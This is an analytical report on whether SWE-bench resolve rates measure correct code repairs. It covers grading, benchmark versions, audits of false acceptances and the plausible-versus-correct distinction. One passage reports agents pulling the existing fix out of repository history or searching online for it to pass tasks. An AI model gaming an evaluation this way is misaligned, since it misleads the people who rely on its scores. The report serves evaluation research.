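# Whether SWE-bench resolve rates measure correct repairs, and the case for scoring tests and correctness separately

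## How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule) for AI systems that repair and extend software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced it with 2,294 problems from the public records of 12 Python projects. Each problem is a real user's request that the project's developers have since dealt with. An AI system gets the request and the code, changes the code, and passes or fails.

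Most open-source projects keep their code on the hosting site GitHub in a repository, which contains the project's files and the history of every change to them. Users report bugs and request features by writing issues in ordinary language on the project's public tracker. Someone with a solution then opens a pull request containing a patch, a line-by-line list of code changes. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the code if they are satisfied. Many pull requests also add or change unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the project's code and check the result against an expected one.

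One task in the benchmark comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" with an error about an unassigned variable. The pull request that fixed the crash also added a line of test code that calls kernS on the same text and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task, with a clear report and a test that matches it.

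### From merged pull request to task

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests to popular projects such as Django, matplotlib and scikit-learn. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if it used a phrase such as "fixes #24" to refer to an issue, and if it edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates. A script then split each candidate's changes by file path, putting edits to test files in the test patch and everything else in the reference patch. The reference patch is the human-written solution, which much of the literature calls the gold patch.

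For each candidate, they then installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the test patch and ran the tests. Next they added the reference patch and ran the same tests again. Scoring uses two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails in the first run and passes in the second, as the kernS test does, because the original code crashes and the repaired code does not. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and is used to catch damage to things that already worked.

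The team removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. It also removed those whose first run produced certain errors about missing names. These errors suggested that the tests called a function introduced by the reference patch, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

For each task, an agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the fix, but not the test patch, the reference patch or the pull request discussion. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In 2023 the models had no tools. A search routine picked files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in a single pass. Current agents explore the repository and can run any code in it, including the project's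 existing tests and new tests they write. The benchmark ignores those new tests and grades only the patch.

A repository contains its own history, so a careless copy may give the agent the later fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected runs in which agents dug existing fixes out of the history or looked for the repaired code online. To prevent this, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the old history and blocking GitHub's addresses. Epoch AI similarly deletes all history after the date of the issue and allows no network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

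### Grading one patch

The grading is automatic. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues set out, a script does the following for each patch:

1. Reset the repository to its state just before the original pull request.
2. Switch to an environment with the right versions of Python and other software, and install the project.
3. Apply the test patch, so that the hidden tests are in place.
4. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit the files, tidy up its formatting and try once more; if that fails too, the score is 0.
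5. Run the relevant test files and record the result of every test.
6. Look up each fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in that record. If all of them passed, the task counts as resolved. A test that is missing from the record counts as failed.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails one test out of a hundred gets the same zero as an empty patch. Step 6 determines the verdict solely by comparing two lists of test results, without anyone reading the code.

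The headline score is the share of tasks with a positive verdict. Write rᵢ = 1 if the patch for task i passes every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test of that task, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise. Over N tasks,

**resolve rate = 100% × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N**

The number of tasks, N, varies a little between evaluators. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in the best-known version because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5. The effect is small. Epoch calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks would move one model's published score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

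The choice of tests in step 5 matters more. The script runs every test, old and new, in the test files that the original pull request changed, and none of the project's other tests. A patch that repairs kernS but breaks another part of SymPy therefore still counts as "resolved" if the tests for that part are in a file the pull request didn't change. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the same limit applies to the later, curated version of the benchmark. The script also ignores tests that failed both before and after the reference patch, and tests that the reference patch broke.

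SWE-bench codebases average 438,000 lines, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A few tasks with very large test suites raise the averages to 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and about 121 tests in all. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test determines whether the reported problem is gone, although that test may contain several checks.

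### The versions

Few people now report scores on the original set. Its designers also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI and the benchmark's designers released in August 2024, became the standard version.

OpenAI had noticed that some of the original tasks were close to impossible, so it hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 of them, with three people on each task. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue left out information a solver would need, and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Those ratings and a few other problems the reviewers reported removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, taking as many of the harder ones as it could and choosing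 the rest at random.

Both of those ratings concern unfairness to the agent. Reviewers had no scale for the opposite fault, a test so weak that a wrong patch passes, though they could mention it in a free-text box for other major problems. The emphasis fits OpenAI's stated aim, which was to stop the benchmark from *underestimating* what models can do. But it means that "Verified" mainly indicates that people checked whether a good solution could pass.

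Reviewers estimated that about 90% of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. Nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its tasks are longer, may take a professional hours or days, and often involve several files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, which people checked and supplemented with context so that each one is solvable. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI withholds the others, some of which come from commercial codebases, partly to keep them out of models' training data. Grading still uses new tests for the requested change and old tests for everything around it.

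Other versions of SWE-bench extend the same method. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model.

### The scores and their uses

In the first results, from 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that needed editing. By August 2024 the best agents had reached about 20%.

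OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of tasks on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with no change to the model. Part of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed tasks that nobody could pass. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's score on one version from its score on another.

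Scores on Verified itself rose steeply. The best entry on the public leaderboard stood at 76.8% in September 2025, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). The record was 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that progress had slowed. Progress later sped up, and on September 1, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, or 485 of 500 tasks, and two other models above 96%. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard, saying that scores have saturated.

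Scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose, but faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The news site Leodex attributes the 80.3% score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

All these scores depend on both the model and its scaffold. One small OpenAI model scored 37.4% on SWE-bench Pro when CAIS ran it with a bare command line, and 52.1% with OpenAI's own coding tool. For this reason, Vals AI runs nearly every model on the same minimal scaffold, whereas developers tend to publish results from setups they chose themselves.

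Results on Verified became a standard part of AI companies' announcements of new models. Firms that sell coding tools compete on the public leaderboard, where Martinez and Franch traced 74 of 133 entries on Verified to industry and 42 to universities. Researchers also rely on the benchmark. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 849 studies that cite it.

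The highest-stakes use of SWE-bench is in safety policy. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track whether its models are acquiring dangerous abilities, including the ability to act autonomously. In 2024 it made software engineering skill a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy, with SWE-bench as one of several measures. The company has since written that such results inform its decisions on deployment and safety, and that a flawed evaluation can misrepresent a safety case. Resolve rates could hide a risk if they are too low, and could raise a false alarm or give a product an undeserved reputation if they are too high.

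By late 2026 the benchmark had lost some of this standing. OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified and withdrawn its recommendation of Pro after finding faults in both. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed". The coding company Cognition launched a model in September, and the results table in its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) covered four benchmarks but not SWE-bench. Other developers still use SWE-bench. For example, the developers of Intern-S2-Preview ran both Pro and Multilingual in August.

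The rule for judging a single patch has hardly changed, but descriptions of it differ. Jimenez and colleagues presented it as a convention, writing that if the patch applies and every test passes, "we consider the proposed solution to have successfully resolved the issue". When OpenAI introduced Verified, it made a much stronger claim about the code, that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". In the SymPy task, the test line that the pull request added checks only one expression, but users can give kernS any number of others, so a "resolved" verdict leaves open whether the repair works for those.

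## What it means for a repair to be correct

People who call a patch correct may mean that it passes some tests, that it behaves exactly like the human fix, that it does what the project needs, or that the maintainers would merge it. A patch can meet any one of these standards and fail another. SWE-bench checks only whether the patch passes tests.

### Four standards

P(x) is what the program does on input x with the patch applied, and R(x) is what it does with the reference patch instead.

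1. A patch is *plausible* if it passes a given test suite. A suite is a finite list of inputs, each with a check on the result, and P(x) has to pass the check for every input on the list. The same patch can be plausible under one suite and not under another.
2. A patch is *equivalent to the reference* if P(x) = R(x) for every possible input x.
3. A patch is *semantically correct* if, for every input x that the project supports, P(x) is one of the results that the requirement allows. The requirement includes what the issue asks for and any existing behaviour that the issue gives no reason to change.
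4. A patch is *acceptable to maintainers* if the people who run the project would merge it.

Suppose a calendar function gives February 2024 only 28 days. A user reports this, and the developers add a test that expects 29. A patch that adds the rule "if the year is 2024, return 29" passes the test. The reference patch returns 29 for every year divisible by four, so the two patches return different results for 2028. The first patch is plausible but not equivalent to the reference.

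If the function is supposed to handle 1900, the reference patch is also wrong, because 1900 was divisible by four but was not a leap year. Another programmer could write the same rule in different words, and that patch would be equivalent to the reference but still fail the requirement. A patch with the full calendar rule meets the requirement, which it can do only by behaving differently from the reference. A patch with a hand-typed table of 400 entries could also get every year right and so be semantically correct, but a maintainer would probably ask for the one-line rule instead.

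A merged patch can also be incorrect, and a correct patch can fail the tests. The maintainers in this example merged a reference patch that treats 1900 as a leap year. If its developer had also written a test expecting 29 days in February 1900, the patch with the full calendar rule would have failed the suite.

Equivalence is also too strict about inputs that nobody is supposed to use. If someone asks for the thirteenth month, one patch may crash and another may return nothing, and the requirement allows both. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the reference, and judged four certainly correct. In two of the four, the difference came from changes in the reference patch unrelated to the issue. In the other two, it appeared only on inputs for which the program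 has no defined behaviour.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between plausible and correct patches comes from research on automated program repair that predates today's coding agents. A typical repair tool took a faulty program and a test suite with at least one failing test, generated many small edits, and kept any edit that made all the tests pass. The best-known tool was GenProg, whose developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

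In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reapplied GenProg's 414 reported patches and compared the patched programs' output with the correct output. Only 110 patches gave the correct output on the inputs in their own test suites. The other 304 had passed because the test scripts were faulty. Some scripts checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, which usually signals success, and ignored what it had printed. For bugs in the PHP language, the patched copy of PHP ran the script that tested the patch, so a bad enough patch could break the test itself.

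Qi and colleagues then found that only five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, covering two of the 105 bugs. For each of the other patches, they had a test that exposed the fault. Of the 110 patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. To show how weak the tests were, they built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

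Qi and colleagues describe a pattern called "check elimination". A program contains a safety check that sometimes raises a false alarm. The test suite covers the false alarm but not the cases where the check is needed, so a patch that deletes the check passes every test. In libtiff, a library for image files, such patches brought back a known security hole.

These tools worked without a written description of the bug, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of modern agents. But the logical point applies to any system judged by a finite test suite.

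Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by adapting the machine learning practice of training a model on one set of data and evaluating it on another. They collected 998 faulty student-written versions of six small programs from a beginners' course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, from the instructor's solution. A repair tool could use the first suite to find a patch, and the researchers then ran the patch on the second.

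The median patch from each of two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75.0% of the held-out ones. This is called *test-suite overfitting*, where a patch fits the tests used to construct it but fails to generalise to other inputs. Giving the tools more of the instructor's tests reduced overfitting, but cutting patches down to their essential edits did not. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to worsen its results on the held-out suite than to improve them. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, so human-written patches are not necessarily correct either.

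The term "overfitting" describes SWE-bench less well, as Wang and colleagues point out, because an agent never sees the tests that decide its score. When a wrong patch passes, the agent usually didn't know about the gap in the tests that allowed it. Agents can still overfit to tests that they can see, including the ones they write themselves. Contamination is a separate problem from weak tests, because a model that saw the human fix during training may pass even a very thorough suite, and tests may be very weak even for a task that is new to every model.

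### The oracle problem

More tests might help, and a computer can generate millions of test inputs, but it's much harder to know the right answer for each one. Software engineers call whatever supplies that answer a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and what the program did in response, and returns true or false. It is partial because it may return no verdict for many inputs.

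Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, which is always right and which testers can hardly ever consult. For an oracle D and a test record a:

- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts really is acceptable.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is acceptable.

Real oracles generally can't be both sound and complete. When judging whole patches, an unsound oracle produces false acceptances (incorrect patches that count as resolved), and an incomplete one produces false rejections (correct patches that count as failed). When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the software is for.

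In SWE-bench, the oracle consists of the checks that developers wrote into the project's tests. These checks can cover too few inputs or expect the wrong result. In the calendar example, the suite checks 2024 correctly but doesn't check 2028, so more inputs would help. More inputs would not correct a check that expects 29 days in February 1900, because the expected value itself is wrong.

Researchers who want more tests often use the reference patch as the oracle. They run it on a new input, record the result, and expect every other patch to match. They can generate as many expected results as they like this way, but they are then checking whether a patch matches the reference rather than whether it meets the requirement. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports a trial of the method with 4,477,707 generated tests and 638 patches for bugs in Java programs. Researchers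 had earlier labelled 257 of those patches correct, and the tests contradicted 16 of the labels. On inspection, ten of these labels were wrong, and the other six contradictions were false alarms. The false alarms came partly from inputs that the code was never meant to handle and partly from peculiarities of the human-written reference patches. Reference-based tests can catch errors that human readers missed, but someone has to look at each disagreement before calling the patch wrong.

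### Two disputed repairs

The first case is a SWE-bench task called sympy-22714. SymPy can represent points in the plane, but it raises an error if a point's coordinates are imaginary numbers. Its evaluate(False) setting keeps expressions as written instead of working them out. A user found that with this setting on, SymPy rejected the point (1, 2), whose coordinates are real, with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted."

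The fault was in SymPy's check, which takes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises the error if the result counts as true. With evaluation off, the imaginary part stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even when its value is zero. The reference patch fixes the check so that it raises the error only if the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. A patch by an agent called CodeStory skips the check whenever evaluation is off.

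CodeStory's patch passes the benchmark's tests, and SymPy now accepts the point (1, 2). But it also accepts a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, which it should reject. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with PatchDiff, their tool for generating tests on which two patches behave differently. Qi and colleagues had called this kind of fault check elimination.

Wang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it meets the requirements in the issue without introducing errors, and they judged this one incorrect. That seems right, and the patch does more than differ from the reference. The issue doesn't mention coordinates that really are imaginary, but the rule against them was in the code before anyone wrote a patch, and the user had complained about a mistaken alarm, not about the rule. For the same reasons, it is a weak argument that a user who turns evaluation off has asked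 SymPy for fewer checks.

The second case, django-10973, is harder. Django has a component that opens a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database. The task is to rewrite this component to start the database program with Python's subprocess.run function and pass the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another. Since subprocess.run accepts only text in these variables, the reference patch converts the password to text with str(). The test uses the password "secret", which is already text.

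In *SWE-ABS*, a project to strengthen the benchmark's tests, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that pass the existing tests but leave out the conversion. These patches fail when the password is an integer. Yu and colleagues added a test with non-text passwords and regard the 25 patches as violating the requirement.

There is a reasonable case for that view. Django's settings are Python code, so a user can easily write a numeric password without quotation marks. A developer who switches to a function that accepts only text is responsible for supplying text, as the reference patch does.

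There is also a reasonable case that the 25 patches are correct. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request for a different way of passing the password, with no mention of types. A password is normally text, as it is in the pull request's own test, and the developer may have added str() out of habit. If Django's developers never promised to accept integers, the patches meet the requirement and the added test wrongly rejects all 25.

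The old code could help settle the question. If it accepted integer passwords, the patches break something that used to work, as CodeStory's patch did in SymPy. If it also failed on them, the patches don't break anything that worked before. The reference patch can't settle the question alone, because the dispute is about whether one of its details matters. In the SymPy case, the older code and its error message provided separate evidence for the requirement. Without similar evidence for Django, it is fairer to label the patches "undecided" than "incorrect".

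Some issues specify even less. In matplotlib-25311, the plotting library crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. An agent's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure loses its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The reference patch keeps the link. The issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs that link. Wang and colleagues recorded the patch's correctness as uncertain.

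### How far reviewers agree

If correctness depends on judgement, it matters whether competent people agree. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) recruited 35 professional developers to review 189 patches from eight repair tools, with five developers on each patch. The reviewers saw the human patch, the tool's patch, the source code and the failing tests, then answered yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

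All five reviewers agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62.4%), judging 95 incorrect and 23 correct. A majority agreed on 187. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.691 between pairs of reviewers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a common scale, 0.691 counts as "substantial" agreement.

Some of the disagreement came from reviewers' mistakes. The researchers wrote to 11 reviewers who had dissented from a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been outvoted. Of the eight who replied, five changed their answer to match the majority and three kept theirs. One of those three disagreed about the standard rather than the code, pointing to a small difference that other people might ignore.

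The builders of repair tools were more lenient than the panel. Their labels differed from the panel's on 13 of the 118 unanimous patches. The panel judged all 13 incorrect, while the builders had called six correct and left seven undecided. Undecided patches are easy to overlook when tools are ranked. *Decided or Open?* (2026) identifies no earlier evaluation of repair tools that reports whether its ranking depends on the patches that nobody labelled.

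Agreement also varies with the mix of patches. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), 27 undergraduates judged 174 patches by much the same method and were unanimous on 153 (87.9%). But tool builders had already labelled all of these patches correct, so the students saw few doubtful ones.

Both groups compared patches with a human fix, so they were judging equivalence and didn't have to decide what the project needed. Le and colleagues note that their reviewers were not the developers who had fixed the bugs. A reviewer could see that a Django patch without str() differs from the reference and still not know whether the difference matters. The agreement figures therefore don't measure how reliably people judge semantic correctness. An algorithm can't take over the comparison entirely either, because computer scientists have proved that no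 general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

### Five things to record about a verdict

A verdict of "correct" can rest on very different kinds of evidence, so *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators publish a five-part profile with each verdict. Wu, Feng and colleagues tried the profile on 33 studies and benchmarks, from GenProg's time to the present.

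*Test provenance and exposure* covers who wrote the tests, when and from what material, and how much of them the agent saw. Readers can use it to tell which tests could have shaped the patch and which checked it independently. Hiding a test's code is not enough to make the test independent. Wu and colleagues classify a test as visible even if the agent learns only whether each attempt passed, provided it uses that result to choose among its patches.

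*Behavioural scope* is the range of behaviour that the tests exercise, including the reported bug, older features and the kinds of input. Readers can use it to tell how far the claim of correctness extends. For sympy-22714, the record would list tests with evaluation off for ordinary coordinates but not for imaginary ones, and a careful reader could spot the gap without seeing any patch.

*Oracle basis and dependence* means where the expected results come from and anything that source shares with the source of the patch. If one model writes both the patch and the test, both can contain the same misreading of the issue, so a pass is weaker evidence that the patch is correct. For the integer password in django-10973, this entry would record whether the expected result came from Django's documented behaviour or only from the reference patch.

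*Execution integrity* concerns what happened when the tests ran: the software versions, the tests the evaluator skipped, any errors and timeouts, and the results of repeated runs. With this information, a reader can judge whether a recorded pass was real. Because it was missing, 304 of GenProg's patches counted as repairs even though they failed their own tests.

*Label adjudication* describes how someone went from test results to calling a patch "correct", including the decision rule, the reviewers, their disagreements and the cases they couldn't decide. It separates the test results from the judgement about whether the patch meets the requirement. An ordinary SWE-bench verdict has a decision rule but no reviewer and no category for undecided patches.

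Wu and colleagues don't add the parts up into a score, because strength in one need not make up for weakness in another. For example, a test suite can be perfectly executed but too narrow, or broad but contain wrong answers. The team checked its own coding of the 33 studies but did not have separate people code them independently, so nobody yet knows how often two readers would fill in the same profile for the same verdict.

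## Incorrect patches that pass the tests

The published data on SWE-bench Verified support estimates of the share of passing patches that are false acceptances ranging from about 1% to 31%. Most of that range comes from differences in how hard researchers looked for faults and how they treated patches they couldn't judge.

### How a wrong patch gets through

Sometimes the project already has a test that would catch the fault, but in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run. In django-13279, the agent has to make Django store session data (what a website remembers about a visitor) in an older format when a particular setting is on. CodeStory's patch passes the tests that SWE-bench runs, but Wang and colleagues found that it fails a Django test for the function that reads the older format. The patched code apparently writes data that Django can't read back.

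In other cases no test reaches the faulty code. CodeStory's patch for sympy-20801 has a line that handles an error type called SympifyError, but nothing in the file defines that name. Python looks up a name only when it executes the line. No test in the suite executes this one, but a user whose input reached it would see a crash.

Engineers look for such gaps by measuring *coverage*, the share of code lines that a test suite executes. High coverage is not enough, because a test can execute a faulty line and still pass. Its assertions, the checks on the result, may ignore the part that went wrong. GenProg's test scripts that checked only the exit code were an extreme case. The input may also be too simple to expose the fault.

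An example of an easy input comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, and the issue asked for it to handle missing data. The pull request's test blanks out both coordinates of a few points. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The lengths always match in the test, but they differ if a point lacks only its x value, so the function fails on data it was supposed to handle. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) exposed the fault by adding a test with one missing x value.

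They also found a fault in the grading software. SWE-bench uses a parser, a short script, to extract test names and outcomes from the text that a test run prints. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description with the outcome on the next. For one such test in django-13710, the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. In django-15278, it failed to read 55 pass-to-pass tests properly. If a test is missing from the list of required tests, a patch can break it without penalty.

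After repairing the parser, UTBoost corrected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Most of these errors were harmless. Across 45 agents, the repair turned only 79 passes on Verified and 64 on SWE-bench Lite into failures.

### Early audits

In the first audit, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers independently compared each of 251 patches with its reference patch. The patches came from an early agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, and had all passed the original SWE-bench's tests. The researchers concluded that 78 (31.1%) had passed because of weak tests: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the reference. They also attributed 25 (22.3%) of the agent's 112 passing patches on Verified to weak tests. The percentages differ between versions of the paper, and these come from the second,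 dated 10 October 2024.

In the paper's best-known result, the agent's resolve rate drops from 12.47% to 3.97% when the suspicious patches are removed. Less than half of that drop, 3.4 of the 8.5 percentage points, comes from the 78 patches that passed because of weak tests. Another 3.6 points come from 82 patches for issues whose text or comments gave away the solution, and the last 1.5 come from 35 patches that the official results listed as resolved without confirmation in the logs.

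Some of the 78 verdicts are also open to question, because the reviewers compared code and did not have to produce a test that the patch fails. A patch in a different file from the reference may still be a good repair. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix is a patch meant to make a Django set class reversible. The class stores its items as the keys of a dictionary. The reviewers objected that the reference reverses the whole dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only its keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields only its keys in reverse order, so the objection doesn't show that the two patches behave differently.

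UTBoost checked patches with new tests, which anyone can rerun, instead of relying on reading alone. For each task, GPT-4o used the issue, the pull request's tests and the project's code to choose where to add tests, narrowing the location from files to functions to lines. It then made 61 attempts per task to write new tests. UTBoost ran these tests on the reference patch and on each agent patch that had passed the original tests, and treated any difference in the results as suspicious. Two of the researchers then reviewed the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

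"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" identified inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks, or 36 distinct tasks because the two sets overlap. New tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those Verified tasks and 170 of the 599 that had passed on the Lite tasks. After repairs to the parser that reads SWE-bench's test logs, the total number of patches wrongly marked as passing was 345, with 169 on Verified and 176 on Lite. Patches that failed on both grounds were counted once. The top agent's resolve rate on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%.

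The 584 patches all belong to tasks where the team had already found a weak test, so 92 out of 584 is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. A later comparison gives a better idea of the overall effect. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's added tests on 11,041 passing patches from newer agents, and 105 of them failed, or just under 1%. This is a lower bound, because the added tests were limited to what GPT-4o could generate in 2024 for $1.60 per task, and a patch that passes them may still be wrong.

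### Searching for differences in behaviour

Wang and colleagues audited 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands. They first ran every existing test file in each project, instead of only those that the pull request changed. A patch failed this check if any test passed with the reference patch but not with the agent's. The researchers repeated each such test 20 times with the reference patch to exclude tests with inconsistent results, and they ignored tests of coding style, such as a ban on trailing whitespace.

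Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the wider suite, which lowers the three agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. This evidence of false acceptance is hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, the reference patch passes them, and a careful programmer would have run them before submitting a patch.

For faults that the developers' tests also miss, the team built PatchDiff, which works like this:

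1. Compare the two patches, ignoring comments, and stop if they are identical.
2. List the functions that either patch changes. Run the project's tests and trace every chain of calls from a test to one of these functions. The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a target. Developers test it directly, so they probably have firm expectations of what it should do.
3. Keep at most ten targets, choosing those with the fewest calls between them and the changed code.
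4. For each target, show a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests reach the change. Request a test file that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and collect ten answers.
5. If some tests fail with both patches, let the model correct them until they pass with the reference patch, for at most two rounds.
6. Throw out tests that call anything other than a target directly. Run the rest 20 times with each patch, and keep a test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

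PatchDiff found differences for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The developers' full test suites had caught only 45 of these. PatchDiff seems much better suited to the job than general-purpose test generators. On 133 patches where the team could try all three tools, it found differences for 56, and the generators Pynguin and CoverUp found none. However, Pynguin produced tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for 40, so the gap is partly due to the generators' failure to produce tests.

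To find out how often such a difference is an error, one of the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something else. Six repaired only part of the problem. In scikit-learn-14496, for example, a clustering tool crashed when users set one of its parameters to a fraction between 0 and 1, and the patched version still crashed for some fractions. Three patches contained harmful changes unrelated to the repair, such as a repeated line in django-15104 that puts duplicate items in a list. The last two had plain coding mistakes, such as the undefined name in sympy-20801.

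Agents more often did too much than too little. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the reference patch because the agent added or altered behaviour that the reference did not, and four differed because they left out something the reference did. Most of the others attempted the same change as the reference but implemented it differently. Eight of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because of something the agent had added, although extra checks for unusual inputs can make a program more robust.

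### From 77 patches to an error rate

Wang and colleagues extrapolate from the 77 patches to all 877. If 22 in every 77 of the patches with differences are incorrect, then about 74 of the 260 are. The developers' full suites had also caught 23 patches for which PatchDiff found no difference. Together:

**(260 × 22/77 + 23) / 877 = (74.3 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11.1%**

The paper reports this as 11.0%. It gives the resulting inflation of the resolve rate as 6.4 percentage points in the main text and 6.2 in the abstract. The arithmetic above gives about 6.5.

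The formula counts all 51 undecided patches as if they were correct. The estimate changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Incorrect patches out of 877 | Share | Inflation of resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only faults actually found | 79 | 9.0% | 5.3 points |
| Extrapolate; no undecided patch is wrong | 97 | 11.1% | 6.5 points |
| Extrapolate; half the undecided patches are wrong | 183 | 20.9% | 12.2 points |
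| Extrapolate; all undecided patches are wrong | 269 | 30.7% | 18.0 points |

The 79 patches in the first row are the 68 that failed the developers' suites plus the 11 in the sample that passed those suites but were incorrect. The 9.0% figure is the firmest in the study because it involves no extrapolation.

The undecided patches affect the 11.1% estimate more than the sample size does. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.4 percentage points for a sample of 77, which could raise the estimate to about 14%. Counting the undecided patches as wrong would nearly triple it. That is surely too harsh, since the issues don't specify the disputed behaviour, as in matplotlib-25311, but it is just as unlikely that all 51 patches are correct.

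Every row of the table also counts the remaining 594 patches, in which neither method found a fault, as correct. PatchDiff relied on a small, cheap model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably find more differences. In their audit of such studies, Wu and colleagues report only the raw counts and not the 11%, on the grounds that the extrapolation depends on the study's sampling assumptions.

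### Writing tests to defeat wrong patches

UTBoost and PatchDiff both start from a patch that an agent has submitted. SWE-ABS, by UTBoost researchers Boxi Yu and Pinjia He and their colleagues, instead has a model write wrong patches on purpose and then builds tests to reject them. The idea comes from mutation testing, an old technique in which engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

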